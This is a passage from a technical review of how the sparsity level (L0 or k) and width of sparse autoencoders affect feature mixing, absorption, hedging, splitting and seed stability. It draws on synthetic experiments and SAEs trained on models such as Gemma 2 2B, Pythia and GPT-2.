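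This is still mixing, because no latent represents f2 by itself, but it looks more like feature absorption, since the combination latent fires in place of the f1 latent. *How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries* (Dorrell, 2026) reaches a similar result for SAEs with an L1 penalty, proving that no latent in an optimal dictionary is active only when another latent is. Separate latents for f1 and f2 would break this rule because f2 occurs only with f1, whereas latents for "f1 alone" and "f1 with f2" would satisfy it because they are never active together.

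Peng and colleagues compare this merging to someone who can use only a few words and always sees a tree beside a sidewalk, and so might coin the word "sidewalktree". They also prove that if the active features occur in a rich enough variety of strengths, no dictionary can reproduce everything exactly with fewer active latents than active features. In the two-feature example, the combination latent is perfect only because f1 and f2 always have equal magnitudes when they occur together. If each magnitude varied independently around 1 with a standard deviation of 0.15, the loss would be about 0.009. That is still far below 0.4, so the combination would still be a good choice at an L0 of 1.

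The blurred latent reappears when f2 also occurs alone. Suppose f1 alone, f2 alone and both together each make up a third of the inputs. The correct dictionary then has a loss of 0.333, while the best pair of latents has a loss of 0.127. In that pair, one latent matches a single feature and the other is tilted from the second feature towards the combination. So whether low L0 produces a blurred latent or a combination latent depends on how often each feature occurs alone.

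### The general theorem

A second theorem extends the argument to any number of perpendicular features and any k. The SAE again has a tied encoder and no biases, and it uses TopK. For two features f_i and f_j, let A be the event that latent i fires and f_j is active, but latent j isn't among the top k. Suppose A happens on some inputs. This must be true for some pair of features if more than k features are ever active at once.

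Now start from the correct dictionary and tilt latent i slightly towards f_j, so that its direction is proportional to f_i + εf_j. Let m_i and m_j be the magnitudes of the two features. On inputs in A, the error from these two features becomes

(m_j − εm_i)² / (1 + ε²)

At ε = 0 this is m_j², the cost of missing f_j entirely, and its slope is −2m_i m_j. On all other inputs, the tilt either has no effect or adds an error proportional to ε², which is negligible when ε is tiny. The slope of the expected loss at the correct dictionary is therefore

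−2 P(A) E[m_i m_j | A]

where E[m_i m_j | A] is the average of m_i m_j over inputs in A. Both magnitudes are positive there, so the slope is negative and a small tilt always lowers the loss. The correct dictionary isn't even a local minimum. This fits the five-feature experiment, in which training left the correct dictionary despite starting there. The same argument applies to every pair of features that can produce event A, which would also help explain why every latent in the 50-feature SAE was mixed.

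The theorem concerns only the first step away from the correct dictionary, so we can't use it to predict where training will end up or how badly the final latents will be mixed.

### Where the theorem and the experiments disagree

The theorem wrongly predicts positive mixing in two of the experiments. Its slope is always negative, so it predicts positive mixing for any two features that sometimes occur together, whether or not they are correlated. In the five-feature model, features with a correlation of −0.4 should occur together on about 6% of inputs, if the correlation is between their on-off states. That is enough for the theorem to apply, but the trained latents took on negative parts of f0. Uncorrelated features occur together more often, on 16% of inputs, but Chanin and Garriga-Alonso found no mixing between them.

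In a remark after the proof, they say that correlation determines the sign of E[m_i m_j | A], so that anti-correlated features produce negative mixing. This can't be right, because A includes only inputs on which both features are active and both magnitudes are positive. The proof itself seems sound, but it applies to a different SAE from the ones they trained, which had untied encoders and biases and used BatchTopK.

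Of these differences, the decoder bias is probably the most important. Let a_i be the activation of latent i, and let r_j be the part of the input along f_j that the SAE fails to reproduce. Tilting the decoder direction of latent i by a small amount ε towards f_j changes r_j to about r_j − εa_i, so the slope of the expected squared error at ε = 0 is −2E[a_i r_j]. Without a bias, r_j is m_j on inputs in A and zero on the other inputs where latent i fires, which gives the theorem's formula.

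A decoder bias adds the same vector to every reconstruction. Training can adjust it until the leftover part along f_j averages zero over all inputs, being positive on some and negative on others. Once that is so, E[a_i r_j] is the covariance of a_i and r_j, and the slope is

−2 Cov(a_i, r_j)

If f_j is more common than usual when latent i fires, the covariance is positive and the latent takes on a positive component of f_j. If f_j is rarer than usual, the bias overestimates it on those inputs, and the latent can correct this with a negative component. If f_j is unrelated to when the latent fires, adding a component of f_j doesn't help. All three predictions match the experiments.

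Dorrell's analysis supports this explanation. He shows that once the bias takes its best value, the best decoder directions depend only on the mean-centered data and activations. They therefore depend on how features vary together rather than how often they coincide. His result is for SAEs with an L1 penalty, but the squared error and free bias play the same role here.

BatchTopK probably matters too. TopK keeps a fixed number of latents on each input, so when latent i fires, latent j is more likely to be dropped. This tends to make r_j larger when latent i fires, even if the features are independent. With BatchTopK and a large batch, the cutoff is nearly the same for every input, and this dependence disappears. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso expect their results to hold for TopK, which they didn't test. If the argument here is right, TopK SAEs would show some positive mixing even between uncorrelated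 features.

Untied encoders don't seem necessary to explain the signs. Tilting the encoder direction along with the decoder direction changes the error only in proportion to ε², so the slope at ε = 0 stays the same. Untied encoders may still affect how much the features mix.

Retraining the five-feature SAEs with the decoder bias fixed at zero would be an easy way to test this explanation. If the explanation is correct, positive mixing should appear between uncorrelated features, and the anti-correlated latents should at least initially move towards f0 instead of away from it.

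### Hedging when the SAE is too narrow

The original hedging experiments, in *Feature Hedging*, provide independent evidence about the bias from SAEs with too few latents. Chanin and colleagues trained SAEs with a single latent on two perpendicular features, each with magnitude 1. The more frequent feature, f1, was active on 25% of inputs, and they varied how f2 depended on f1.

Suppose the latent has an activation of 1 when f1 is active and 0 otherwise. The best decoder bias is then the average input when f1 is inactive, and the best decoder direction is the average input when f1 is active minus that bias. The amount of f2 in the latent should therefore be roughly the probability of f2 when f1 is active minus its probability when f1 is inactive. Without a decoder bias, it would be just the probability of f2 when f1 is active, which can't be negative.

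| Relation of f2 to f1 | Chance of f2 with f1 | Chance of f2 without f1 | Expected f2 in latent, no bias | Expected f2 in latent, with bias | Found in the trained SAE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | 0.2 | 0.2 | +0.2 | 0 | None |
| Only occurs with f1 | 0.2 | 0 | +0.2 | +0.2 | Positive, about a quarter as much as f1 |
| Positively correlated | 0.2 | 0.1 | +0.2 | +0.1 | Positive with a weak L1 penalty, none with a strong one |
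| Anti-correlated | 0.1 | 0.2 | +0.1 | −0.1 | Negative |

The calculation with a bias predicts the correct sign in every row, apart from the effect of a strong penalty. In the independent case, the SAE's decoder bias pointed along f2 with a magnitude of 0.2, as expected. The calculation without a bias fails for independent and anti-correlated features, as does the general theorem.

A stronger L1 penalty removed the mixing between positively correlated features here, even though it usually lowers L0. The mixed latent also fires a little when f2 is active alone, and a strong penalty on this extra firing outweighs the benefit of mixing. The penalty doesn't help with anti-correlated features, because a negative f2 component never makes the latent fire more often. It also doesn't help when f2 occurs only with f1, since the latent is already active on those inputs. TopK and BatchTopK have no such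 penalty, so the result doesn't carry over to lowering k.

When Chanin and colleagues gave the SAE two latents, it recovered both features in the positively correlated and anti-correlated cases, even with the weak penalty, so the earlier mixing occurred because the SAE was too narrow. In an SAE that is too narrow, f2 has no latent of its own. When L0 is too low, f2 has a latent, but that latent can't always fire when f2 is active. In both cases, other latents can lower the squared error by compensating for the missing or inactive latent.

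Three differences can help distinguish hedging from absorption. Hedging affects the encoder and decoder about equally, while in absorption the general latent keeps a clean decoder direction but its encoder learns not to activate it when the specific feature is active. Absorption also requires one feature to imply another, whereas hedging requires only that the features be correlated. Finally, widening an SAE reduces hedging and increases absorption.

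Chanin and colleagues used the link between hedging and SAE width to measure hedging in language models. They added 64 new latents to a trained SAE and trained it further, alongside a copy without them. If an old latent had included part of a missing feature, that part should disappear once the feature has its own latent. They defined the hedging degree as how far the old decoder directions shift along the new ones, minus the shift expected along random directions.

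In one case, a single latent added to an SAE for layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B came to represent CSS stylesheets in web pages. The old latent that lost most of the new latent's direction represented the HTML attribute "rel", which web pages use mainly to link to stylesheets. One would expect hedging between such closely related features.

Among SAEs for the same layer with widths from 128 to 65,536, the narrowest had the highest hedging degree, and none reached zero. Very low L0 values also seemed to increase the hedging degree in BatchTopK SAEs with a width of 8,192, but this effect was much smaller than that of width.

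The hedging degree isn't well suited to detecting the effects of low L0, so this result is weak evidence that low L0 is a minor problem in practice. It measures only the mixing that disappears when an SAE gains new latents. If two features already have latents and the SAE mixes them because k is too small, adding 64 latents with the same k would do little to separate them.

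## What goes wrong when L0 is too high

When L0 is above the true L0, the correct dictionary can reach zero error on synthetic data without noise, but so can many wrong ones, and nothing in particular leads training to the correct one. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso call these wrong dictionaries degenerate solutions. When L0 is below the true L0, by contrast, a wrong dictionary can have a lower error than the correct one.

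### Why spare latents leave the dictionary undetermined

Take two perpendicular features of length 1, f1 and f2, and suppose that every input is either f1 alone or f2 alone, so the true L0 is 1. With two latents and k = 1, an SAE can reproduce every input only if its latents point along f1 and f2. With k = 2, the directions f1 and (f2 − f1)/√2 work just as well. The first latent reproduces f1 by itself. For f2, both latents fire, with activations of 1 and √2:

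1 · f1 + √2 · (f2 − f1)/√2 = f2

A linear encoder can produce these activations. Its first row, f1 + f2, gives 1 on either input, and its second row, √2 · f2, gives 0 on f1 and √2 on f2. Both dictionaries have zero error, so the loss is no lower for the true features.

The wrong dictionary would mislead anyone who tried to interpret it. Its first latent has the right direction but fires on every input, so its activation no longer indicates whether f1 is present. The second fires only on f2, but its direction contains a negative amount of f1, so steering with it would also suppress f1. That direction has a cosine similarity of 0.71 with f2, just above the usual threshold of 0.7 for a match.

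There are infinitely many such dictionaries, because the second latent can point along f2 − c·f1 for any positive c. An SAE's random starting weights may affect which one it learns.

A sparsity penalty can break the tie. If the two features are equally common, the true dictionary uses one active latent per input and the alternative uses 1.5 on average. JumpReLU's penalty therefore favours the true features, and so does an L1 penalty. TopK and BatchTopK have no such penalty, so an SAE is not penalised for using every latent that k allows.

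Research on sparse coding gives a more general limit. *Enforcing Orderedness to Improve Feature Consistency* (2025) describes a condition based on the spark of a dictionary, the smallest number of its directions that are linearly dependent. If the spark is greater than 2m, no vector can be written as two different combinations of m directions. In a space of d dimensions, any d + 1 directions are dependent, so the condition can't hold once m exceeds d/2.

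Song, Muhamed and colleagues (2025) use a related theorem in *Position* to argue that TopK SAEs trained on the same data should learn the same dictionary. The theorem requires zero error and data with enough different combinations of k active features. If k features are never active together, the data can't contain those combinations, so the guarantee doesn't apply.

### What a surplus does in synthetic data

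In Chanin and Garriga-Alonso's 50-feature model, the true L0 is 11. An SAE with an L0 of 18 mixed features in some latents but still learned many others correctly, whereas with an L0 of 5, every latent was wrong.

An SAE's latents can get worse as its L0 rises further above the true L0. In a model with 20 features and a true L0 of about 5, an SAE with an L0 of 6 learned slightly distorted latents, and at an L0 of 8 most latents were badly wrong. One feature, f0, was positively correlated with all the others, but neither SAE showed systematic hedging, in which f0 would appear in all the other latents. In a run that lowered k gradually from 10 to 2, the latents for the rarer features were worst affected while k was too high. All the latents were correct at k = 5, and below that the latents for frequent features became wrong first.

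The two-feature example suggests why rare features might be distorted first. If the latent for f2 contains −f1, the f1 latent must also fire whenever f2 occurs without f1, which uses an extra activation. An L0 of 6 instead of 5 provides one spare activation per input on average, which is enough for ten distorted latents if their features are each active on 10% of inputs, but only two if their features are each active on 50%.

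Setting L0 too high can severely harm feature recovery even as reconstruction improves. In *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation*, Bal (2026) trained TopK SAEs with 128 latents on the eight-dimensional activations of a toy network. The network represented 22 features, each active on 5% of inputs. Bal counted a feature as recovered if at least one latent had an absolute cosine similarity of at least 0.90 with it.

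| k | Reconstruction error | Features recovered |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.0106 | 100% |
| 6 | 0.0017 | 53% |
| 9 | 0.0006 | 23% |
| 13 | 0.0003 | 11% |

Only about 1.1 of the represented features are active on an average input, so even k = 4 is well above the true L0. Using k = 4 didn't harm recovery, perhaps because TopK must use the same k for every input, and 4 is enough for more than 99% of them. Four is also the largest k for which the spark condition can hold in eight dimensions. The experiment tested only four values of k, so we can't tell from it whether exceeding that limit caused the fall in recovery at higher k.

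Several experiments suggest that setting L0 too high does less harm than setting it too low. Song and colleagues trained TopK SAEs on synthetic data with 40 features, exactly eight of which were active on each input. Feature recovery was best at k = 8 and fell more gradually above that value than below it. But the data also had eight dimensions, so the peak could reflect the number of dimensions as well as the number of active features.

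*Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* provides evidence from a larger test on the SynthSAEBench data, which have a true L0 of 34. The score is the average cosine similarity between each true feature and its most similar latent.

| Design | Score at k = 20 | Score at k = 100 |
|---|---|---|
| TopK | 0.644 | 0.825 |
| BatchTopK | 0.322 | 0.489 |
| JumpReLU | 0.441 | 0.499 |
| Matryoshka | 0.309 | 0.375 |

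All four designs scored better at about three times the true L0 than at about 60% of it. But the score measures only directions, and a latent can have the right direction and still fire on the wrong inputs, like the first latent in the two-feature example. On the same benchmark, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso found a trade-off between precision and recall as L0 changed, which this score can't measure.

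### Decoder projections in Gemma 2 2B

Chanin and Garriga-Alonso could look only for indirect signs of mixing in a language model. They trained BatchTopK SAEs on layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B with L0s of 10, 200, 750 and 2,000. They projected training activations onto each latent's decoder direction and plotted a histogram of the projections.

If a latent represents one feature, most activations should have projections close to zero on its direction. A latent that mixes positive and negative parts of many features will overlap with many more activations, so more mixing should widen the central peak of the histogram of projections.

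The peak was wide at L0s of 10 and 2,000 and much narrower at 200. At 750 it was narrower still, but the histogram also had a large hump of projections above 10. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso suspect that at this L0 some latents had become cleaner while others had begun to mix features. If so, an L0 of 750 is too high for some latents and too low for others. They see no reason why every latent should need the same firing threshold, so a range of L0 values may have this problem.

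The reading is plausible, but the histogram combines all the latents, so it can't show whether the narrow peak and the hump come from different ones. A single latent could contribute to both if it projected weakly onto most activations and strongly onto a few.

Part of the hump may also come from latents being active more often. If these SAEs had 32,768 latents, like the others in the paper, about 0.6% of latents would be active on an average token at an L0 of 200, and 2.3% at an L0 of 750. Plotting each latent separately, with different histograms for active and inactive tokens, would show how much of the hump comes from mixing.

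### Why JumpReLU copes better than BatchTopK

Chanin and Garriga-Alonso also trained JumpReLU SAEs on layer 12. At low L0, these behaved similarly to the BatchTopK SAEs. At high L0, the JumpReLU latents overlapped less with one another than the BatchTopK latents did and performed much better on probing tasks.

One likely reason is that JumpReLU learns a threshold for each latent by gradient descent, while BatchTopK has a single threshold for all of them. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso used a version of JumpReLU developed at Anthropic, in which gradients also pass through the thresholds to the SAE's other parameters, so the thresholds and those parameters can adjust to each other. The BatchTopK threshold receives no gradient because it is determined by which scores are kept.

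The measured thresholds fit this explanation. As L0 rose, the BatchTopK threshold fell, as it must for more latents to fire. The JumpReLU thresholds rose on average and became more varied, which suggests that different latents were learning different cutoffs.

BatchTopK can adjust the cutoff for individual latents through the encoder bias, contrary to Chanin and Garriga-Alonso's claim, but this also changes the latents' activations. If the global threshold is 1 and a latent should stay off for scores below 3, a bias of −2 has that effect, but it also turns a score of 5 into an activation of 3. JumpReLU can set the latent's threshold to 3 and leave the activation at 5. Larger encoder weights can correct the BatchTopK activation at one strength, but not at every strength. Encoder biases varied much more between BatchTopK latents than between JumpReLU latents, as one would expect if the biases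 were adjusting BatchTopK's cutoffs in this way.

The other likely reason is that JumpReLU's penalty discourages spare activations. In the toy model with a true L0 of 11, a wide range of penalty coefficients λ produced an L0 close to 11. If each feature has a magnitude near 1, activating its latent reduces the squared error by about 1, while activating a spare latent reduces it by almost nothing. Any λ between those two values should therefore lead to roughly the true L0. (The penalty in these experiments was a smooth approximation to the number of active latents, so the argument is only approximate.)

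This may not happen in a language model, where features probably vary continuously in strength, with no clear gap between real features and spare latents. The λ sweep for one layer and width in Gemma Scope produced L0s from 19 to 207. JumpReLU may still limit the damage in individual latents, but the L0 it reaches in a language model isn't necessarily close to the true one.

### Seeds agree less as k rises

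If a high L0 leaves the dictionary undetermined, SAEs with different random seeds should learn different latents. *Neighbor Crowding Predicts Feature Stability in Sparse Autoencoders* tests this on layer 3 of Pythia-70m, whose activations have 512 dimensions. It compares three TopK SAEs, each with 8,192 latents, at k = 64, 128 and 256. A latent is stable if it has a match in both of the other SAEs, and live if it fires at least 100 times on 1.31 million test tokens.

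| k | Live latents | Stable, as a share of all latents | Stable, as a share of live latents |
|---|---|---|---|
| 64 | 97.3% | 64.2% | about 66% |
| 128 | 89.4% | 55.7% | about 62% |
| 256 | 21.4% | 3.4% | about 16% |

The first two figures in the last column are based on the assumption that all stable latents are live. If that is true, much of the fall between k = 64 and k = 128 comes from latents that rarely or never fire, and agreement among live latents hardly changes.

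Stability drops sharply at k = 256. The 69.3% of latents that never fire account for some of this drop, but only about 16% of the live latents are stable. The drop also remains when the 0.7 threshold is replaced with one adjusted separately for each k. The match rate at k = 256 then rises only to 12.6–15%, compared with 65.7–83.5% at the lower values of k. Near-duplicate latents were rare at every k here, although Song and colleagues suggest that an SAE with spare capacity learns near-duplicates and that training runs then choose between them differently.

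Paulo and Belrose found a similar trend in Pythia 160M, where agreement between seeds fell as k rose and increased with longer training. They argue that feature absorption can't be the main cause of the disagreement, because absorption becomes less common as L0 rises.

*Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* measures stability over many more seeds, using SAEs with 16,384 latents on layer 7 of GPT-2. A latent counts as stable if it reappears in at least 95% of the other runs and unstable if it reappears in at most 5%.

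| Design | L0 | Stable | Unstable | Variance explained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TopK | 32 | 61.9% | 5.3% | 86.2% |
| TopK | 48 | 56.0% | 8.0% | 88.2% |
| TopK | 64 | 52.2% | 9.8% | 89.2% |
| TopK | 80 | 49.9% | 11.8% | 90.2% |
| JumpReLU | 29 | 62.4% | 4.9% | 84.1% |
| JumpReLU | 58 | 62.0% | 3.4% | 88.4% |
| JumpReLU | 93 | 60.2% | 3.8% | 90.2% |
| ReLU with L1 | 62 | 81.0% | 0.3% | 83.3% |
| ReLU with L1 | 91 | 76.4% | 0.6% | 85.6% |

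The TopK SAEs became steadily less stable as k rose, while the JumpReLU SAEs hardly changed. At an L0 of 64, BatchTopK was almost identical to TopK. We would expect this if a penalty breaks ties between dictionaries that reconstruct the activations equally well. The ReLU SAEs were the most stable but explained less of the variance, and their stability also fell somewhat as L0 rose.

Paulo and Belrose also found ReLU SAEs more stable than TopK SAEs at the same L0. But Song and colleagues, who averaged the cosines of matched latents across runs, found the best agreement in TopK SAEs and much lower agreement in ReLU SAEs. The ReLU SAEs had more dead latents, which probably have no close match in another run and so lower the average. The differences between designs may therefore partly reflect how well each training recipe prevents dead latents.

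### Wrong L0 or failed training?

If stability between runs falls as L0 rises, that doesn't by itself show that L0 is too high. *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) calls agreement between runs a prerequisite for recovering any true features, since two runs that learn different dictionaries can't both be right. But runs can also agree on a wrong dictionary. This could happen at low L0, where the same correlations between features push every run towards similar mixtures of them.

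The k at which SAEs trained with different seeds agree best is not necessarily the correct one. Song and colleagues tried values from 20 to 640, and TopK SAEs agreed best at k = 20 on Pythia-160M and k = 80 on layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B. Since 20 was the lowest value they tried, agreement on Pythia-160M might be better still at a lower k. The value for Gemma is less than half of the 200–250 that Chanin and Garriga-Alonso estimate as the correct L0 for the same layer. If their estimate is right, agreement between seeds can't be a reliable guide to the correct L0.

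Training can also fail when k is correct. In *Beyond SAEs*, Choi, Lim and colleagues (2026) generated data with an average of 60 active features in 768 dimensions and trained TopK SAEs with k = 60. With about 3,000 features in the data and as many latents, the average cosine similarity between matched latents and true features was 0.98. It fell to 0.81 with about 6,000 features, 0.23 with 9,000 and 0.18 with 12,000.

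Choi and colleagues then replaced the encoder with an optimisation that finds the best activations for each input separately. With two changes to stabilise training, this recovered the features almost perfectly in every setting. The data therefore contained enough information to identify the features, and the TopK SAEs failed because of how they were trained. The new method also improved agreement between seeds on four vision and language models at similar L0s, so training causes some of the disagreement in those models too.

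Some disagreement between runs may remain even with good training and a suitable L0. *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* found that unstable latents differed between runs but spanned much the same subspace. It reproduced this with 100 synthetic features in 32 dimensions, 20 of which lay in a single plane. The 80 features outside the plane reappeared in nearly every run, while the 20 in it reappeared only about a quarter of the time. The same SAEs learned both groups, so a wrong k is unlikely to explain the difference. In GPT-2, the share of unstable latents levelled off at around 8% after 10 billion training tokens.

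The collapse at k = 256 in Pythia-70m looks mainly like failed training. Only 21.4% of latents were live, so each live latent must have fired on about 15% of tokens on average, compared with 0.8% at k = 64. Stability was close to zero throughout training, from 50 million to 1 billion tokens. All the runs used the same learning rate and the same method for reviving dead latents, and those settings may not have suited k = 256. This k is exactly half the number of dimensions, the highest value at which the spark condition can hold. Such an extreme case is weak evidence about whether 64 or 128 is closer to the correct L0.

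To separate the two explanations, one could take the k = 64 dictionaries, which largely agree across seeds, and continue training them at k = 256. If the latents stayed alive and still agreed across seeds, the collapse would be a failure of training from scratch. If they drifted apart while the error kept falling, the high k itself would be at least partly responsible.

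## How width and sparsity together decide which features appear

In most of the synthetic experiments above, the SAE had one latent per feature. Language models probably represent far more features than any SAE has latents, so width and L0 both restrict what a real SAE can learn.

*Attribution-Guided Distillation of Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) attributes feature splitting to sparsity pressure in a large dictionary, which involves both L0 and width. Researchers usually attribute splitting to width. If L0 also contributes, a wide SAE with a suitable L0 should be able to keep the general latent alongside the narrow ones.

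The most direct test comes from Peng and colleagues, who trained TopK SAEs on two text-embedding models, Google's gemini-embedding-2 and Nvidia's llama-embed-nemotron-8b. An embedding model turns a whole text into a single vector, which has 3,072 entries for Gemini and 4,096 for Nemotron. They used nine SAE widths from 512 to 131,072. In the main sweep, they set k to 32 for widths up to 4,096, to 64 for widths from 8,192 to 32,768, and to 128 for the two largest widths.

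### The recovery principle

Rank the features by how common they are, and let p_i be the share of inputs on which feature i is active. Let T(m) be the sum of these shares over all features ranked below the top m, which is the average number of active features per input that didn't make the top m. Peng and colleagues prove that an SAE with m latents recovers feature i if

p_i ≥ C · T(m)

where C depends on neither m nor the total number of features. They call this the recovery principle. A wider SAE has a smaller T(m), so more features meet the condition, starting with the most common. It should therefore keep many of a narrower SAE's latents and add rarer features, instead of dividing every latent into finer pieces.

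The theorem requires every input to have the same number of active features, K, and the SAE to be allowed K active latents. For any two features, each must sometimes occur without the other. The SAE's error must be within a constant factor of the best possible, and its dictionary can't contain near-duplicate directions.

Even then, the guarantee is weak. If a feature's frequency falls with the square of its rank, the number of features an SAE is guaranteed to find grows only with the square root of its width, so doubling that number takes four times as many latents. In simulations, SAEs recovered many more features than the theorem guarantees.

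A parent feature such as "pet" is active whenever one of its children, such as "dog", is active. The child never occurs without the parent, which breaks the condition that each feature must sometimes occur without the other. For such families, Peng and colleagues prove separately that a wide enough SAE has one latent that fires when the parent is present and one for each child, though the latents' directions may differ from those of the features. This result predicts that if a general latent disappears as SAEs get wider, it should come back when they get wider still.

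### Many latents persist in every wider SAE

Peng and colleagues call a latent persistent if it has a match in every wider SAE. When they matched latents by direction, at the usual cosine threshold of 0.7, 72.6% of Gemini latents and 69.4% of Nemotron latents at width 4,096 were persistent. When they matched latents by the correlation of their activations instead, 59.7% and 66.4% were persistent.

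These rates are high, given that two Gemini SAEs of width 4,096 with different seeds share only 87.0% of their latents. Common latents were also more likely to persist, as the recovery principle predicts. For widths from 16,384 to 65,536, a randomly chosen persistent latent was more common than a randomly chosen non-persistent one about 80–92% of the time. The link between how common a latent was and whether it persisted was weaker in the smallest SAEs.

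For comparison, Peng and colleagues grouped the same embeddings with k-means, a standard clustering method. When they used more clusters, all the clusters became smaller. Wider SAEs instead had about as many broad latents as narrower SAEs, and many more rare ones. The number of rare latents grows partly because an SAE with m latents and k active per text has an average firing rate of at most k/m. This limit doesn't explain why the broad latents remain.

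Persistence was lower at width 512. Two Gemini SAEs of that width with different seeds shared 91.8% of their latents, but only 59.2% of latents persisted in all the wider SAEs. So about a third of the latents that small SAEs learn reliably don't persist in all the wider ones. Many of these may be mixtures that are useful in every small SAE.

Peng and colleagues describe one such mixture in the Gemini SAE of width 4,096. The latent fires on texts about mathematical transforms, electrical transformers and the Transformers toy and film franchise. The SAE of width 131,072 has a separate latent for each topic. Its k is also four times as large, so width alone may not explain the separation.

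### How a parent feature disappears and returns

Peng and colleagues explain splitting with a family of three features, "pet", "cat" and "dog". Suppose they are perpendicular directions of length 1, and every input is either pet + cat or pet + dog, with equal probability. The best dictionary depends on how many latents the SAE has available for the family.

| Latents for the family | Best directions | Active per input | Squared error | Latent that fires on every pet |
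|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (2 pet + cat + dog)/√6 | 1 | 0.5 | Yes, but its direction is mixed |
| 2 | (pet + cat)/√2 and (pet + dog)/√2 | 1 | 0 | None |
| 3 | pet, cat and dog | 2 | 0 | Yes |

With one latent, the SAE reconstructs both inputs as pet + ½ cat + ½ dog. The latent fires exactly when "pet" is present, but its direction also contains some "cat" and "dog", which is an example of hedging. With two latents, each represents one kind of pet, and its direction also includes "pet". The SAE now reconstructs both inputs perfectly, but no latent represents pets in general. With three latents, the SAE can again have a latent for pets in general.

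The example doesn't explain its last step. Two latents already give zero error with only one active per input, so a third can't improve the reconstruction. Separate latents help when the features vary in strength. If the strengths of "pet" and "cat" vary independently around 1 with variance σ², a single pet–cat latent has an expected squared error of σ². Separate latents have no error, but both must be active.

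Whether the parent feature returns therefore depends on L0 as well as width. For "pet" to return, the SAE needs three latents and must be able to use two at once. If k = 1, adding a third latent doesn't bring "pet" back, because the SAE does better by learning a second pet–cat mixture with slightly different proportions. If k = 2 but there are only two latents, the SAE can't represent "pet", "cat" and "dog" separately.

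With JumpReLU, the outcome depends on λ, the penalty for each active latent. The loss per input is σ² + λ with the mixtures and 2λ with the separate latents, so the separate latents have the lower loss only if λ is less than σ². A wider SAE could also learn several pet–cat mixtures in different proportions, which would reduce the error with still only one latent active per input. The parent would then return only at a lower λ. So at a fixed λ, more width can cause more splitting, and lowering λ, which raises L0, can reverse it.

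Another of the theorem's assumptions matters here. Peng and colleagues let a child feature be stronger than its parent. Suppose instead that "cat" is never stronger than "pet". If their strengths are z_cat and z_pet, then

z_pet · pet + z_cat · cat = (z_pet − z_cat) · pet + z_cat · (pet + cat)

The right-hand side is an equally good reconstruction, with one latent for "pet" and one for "pet + cat". If "pet" and "cat" always have equal strengths, the "pet" latent never fires on cats. This is feature absorption, and more width or a larger k wouldn't necessarily remove it. TopK favours neither reconstruction, but a penalty on active latents favours absorption because it needs only one active latent for cats. So a parent feature such as "pet" is least likely to return when the ratio of its strength to that of a child such as "cat" is nearly constant.

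### The "starts with a" latent

Peng and colleagues found a similar sequence in the Gemini SAEs. They embedded 200,000 common English words, one at a time, and looked for the latent that best identified words starting with "a". They chose the latent and its firing threshold on half the words and tested it on the other half. They used the F1 score, which combines the share of "a" words the latent fires on with the share of its firings that are on "a" words.

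The F1 score for "a" fell as the SAEs became wider, then rose again at the largest widths. Several other letters showed the same U-shaped pattern. The table gives the share of words on which the "a" latent fired for each of four of the two-letter beginnings.

| Width | k | "ah" | "ab" | "ap" | "as" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 512 | 32 | 100% | 96% | 88% | 99% |
| 2,048 | 32 | 100% | 24% | 34% | 39% |
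| 131,072 | 128 | 100% | 95% | 93% | 98% |

At width 2,048, there were separate latents for "ab", "ap" and "as", which fired on 78–89% of their words. Their directions also contained part of the "a" direction. Using latents from the largest SAE as stand-ins for the true features, Peng and colleagues found that the "ab" latent was roughly 0.85 of "ab" plus 0.36 of "a". This closely resembles the pet–cat mixture, although the largest SAE's latents look pure by construction, because they are the reference for the measurement.

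The "a" latent was still present at width 2,048. Its direction was mostly that of the "a" latent in the largest SAE, with a coefficient of 0.92, but it failed to fire on most words starting with "ab", "ap" or "as". This is closer to absorption than to a clean split. A test that matched only decoder directions would probably count the latent as persistent, but someone using it to find words starting with "a" would miss many of them. Such cases could help explain why fewer latents persist by activation than by direction.

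Width clearly played a part, because k was 32 at widths 512 and 2,048. But when Peng and colleagues raised k in the smaller SAEs to 128, the value used in the largest ones, the U shape for "a" disappeared. They suggest that splitting may happen mainly because k is too low. Perhaps more width gives the SAE the latents it needs for parent–child mixtures, while a low k makes those mixtures useful.

The evidence for this reading is still limited. The test with k = 128 used only five widths and skipped 2,048, so it could have missed a narrow dip. It also involved spelling features in isolated words, which are unusual for a model that mostly embeds sentences and passages.

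Peng and colleagues also compared the directions of 22 latents for words starting with "a" and for their two-letter beginnings. The median cosine between pairs was 0.144 at width 32,768 and 0.008 at width 131,072. The latents in the larger SAE seem to share much less of a common "a" component, which would be expected if the parent had its own latent. But k also doubled from 64 to 128 between these two SAEs, so the difference could be due to width, k, or both.

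### How many latents change when only k changes

Peng and colleagues trained second versions of three Gemini SAEs and three Nemotron SAEs with k = 128 and the same widths, which allows a direct measurement of the effect of k. They then matched the latents of each new SAE to those of the original. For Gemini, they also retrained the originals with a different seed, which provides the baseline that most released suites lack.

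| Width | Change in k | Matches across k | Matches across seeds | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 512 | 32 to 128 | 76.0% | 91.8% | 15.8 points |
| 4,096 | 32 to 128 | 72.0% | 87.0% | 15.0 points |
| 32,768 | 64 to 128 | 50.3% | 54.5% | 4.2 points |

At width 512, 24.0% of latents had no match when k changed. Changing only the seed would leave 8.2% unmatched, so the change in k accounts for about two thirds of the mismatch. It accounts for a little over half at width 4,096 and less than a tenth at 32,768. The 50.3% mismatch at width 32,768 is therefore not evidence that L0 matters most in wide SAEs, because nearly all of it would occur with a new seed alone.

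The last row also doubles k instead of quadrupling it, so we compare the effect per doubling. Dividing the match rate across k by the match rate across seeds gives 83% at the two smaller widths and 92% at the largest. If each doubling of k has the same proportional effect, it removes about 9% of the reproducible matches at the smaller widths and 8% at the largest. On this measure, width hardly affects sensitivity to k, but it does affect how many latents are reproducible across seeds.

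These estimates come from one pair of seeds at each width. They also assume that the two SAEs compared across k had different seeds. If they shared a seed, the true effect of k is probably larger. All the seed comparisons used the original k. In other experiments, TopK SAEs agreed less across seeds as k rose, so some of the mismatch may arise because latents at k = 128 are less reproducible, rather than because they differ from the originals in a consistent way.

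Nemotron's match rates across k were 80.1%, 80.2% and 55.5%. They follow the same pattern, but there were no extra seeds to compare them with.

These matches use decoder directions, so they probably understate the effect of L0 on how latents behave. For example, the "a" latent's direction stays almost the same while the latent stops firing on most of the relevant words.

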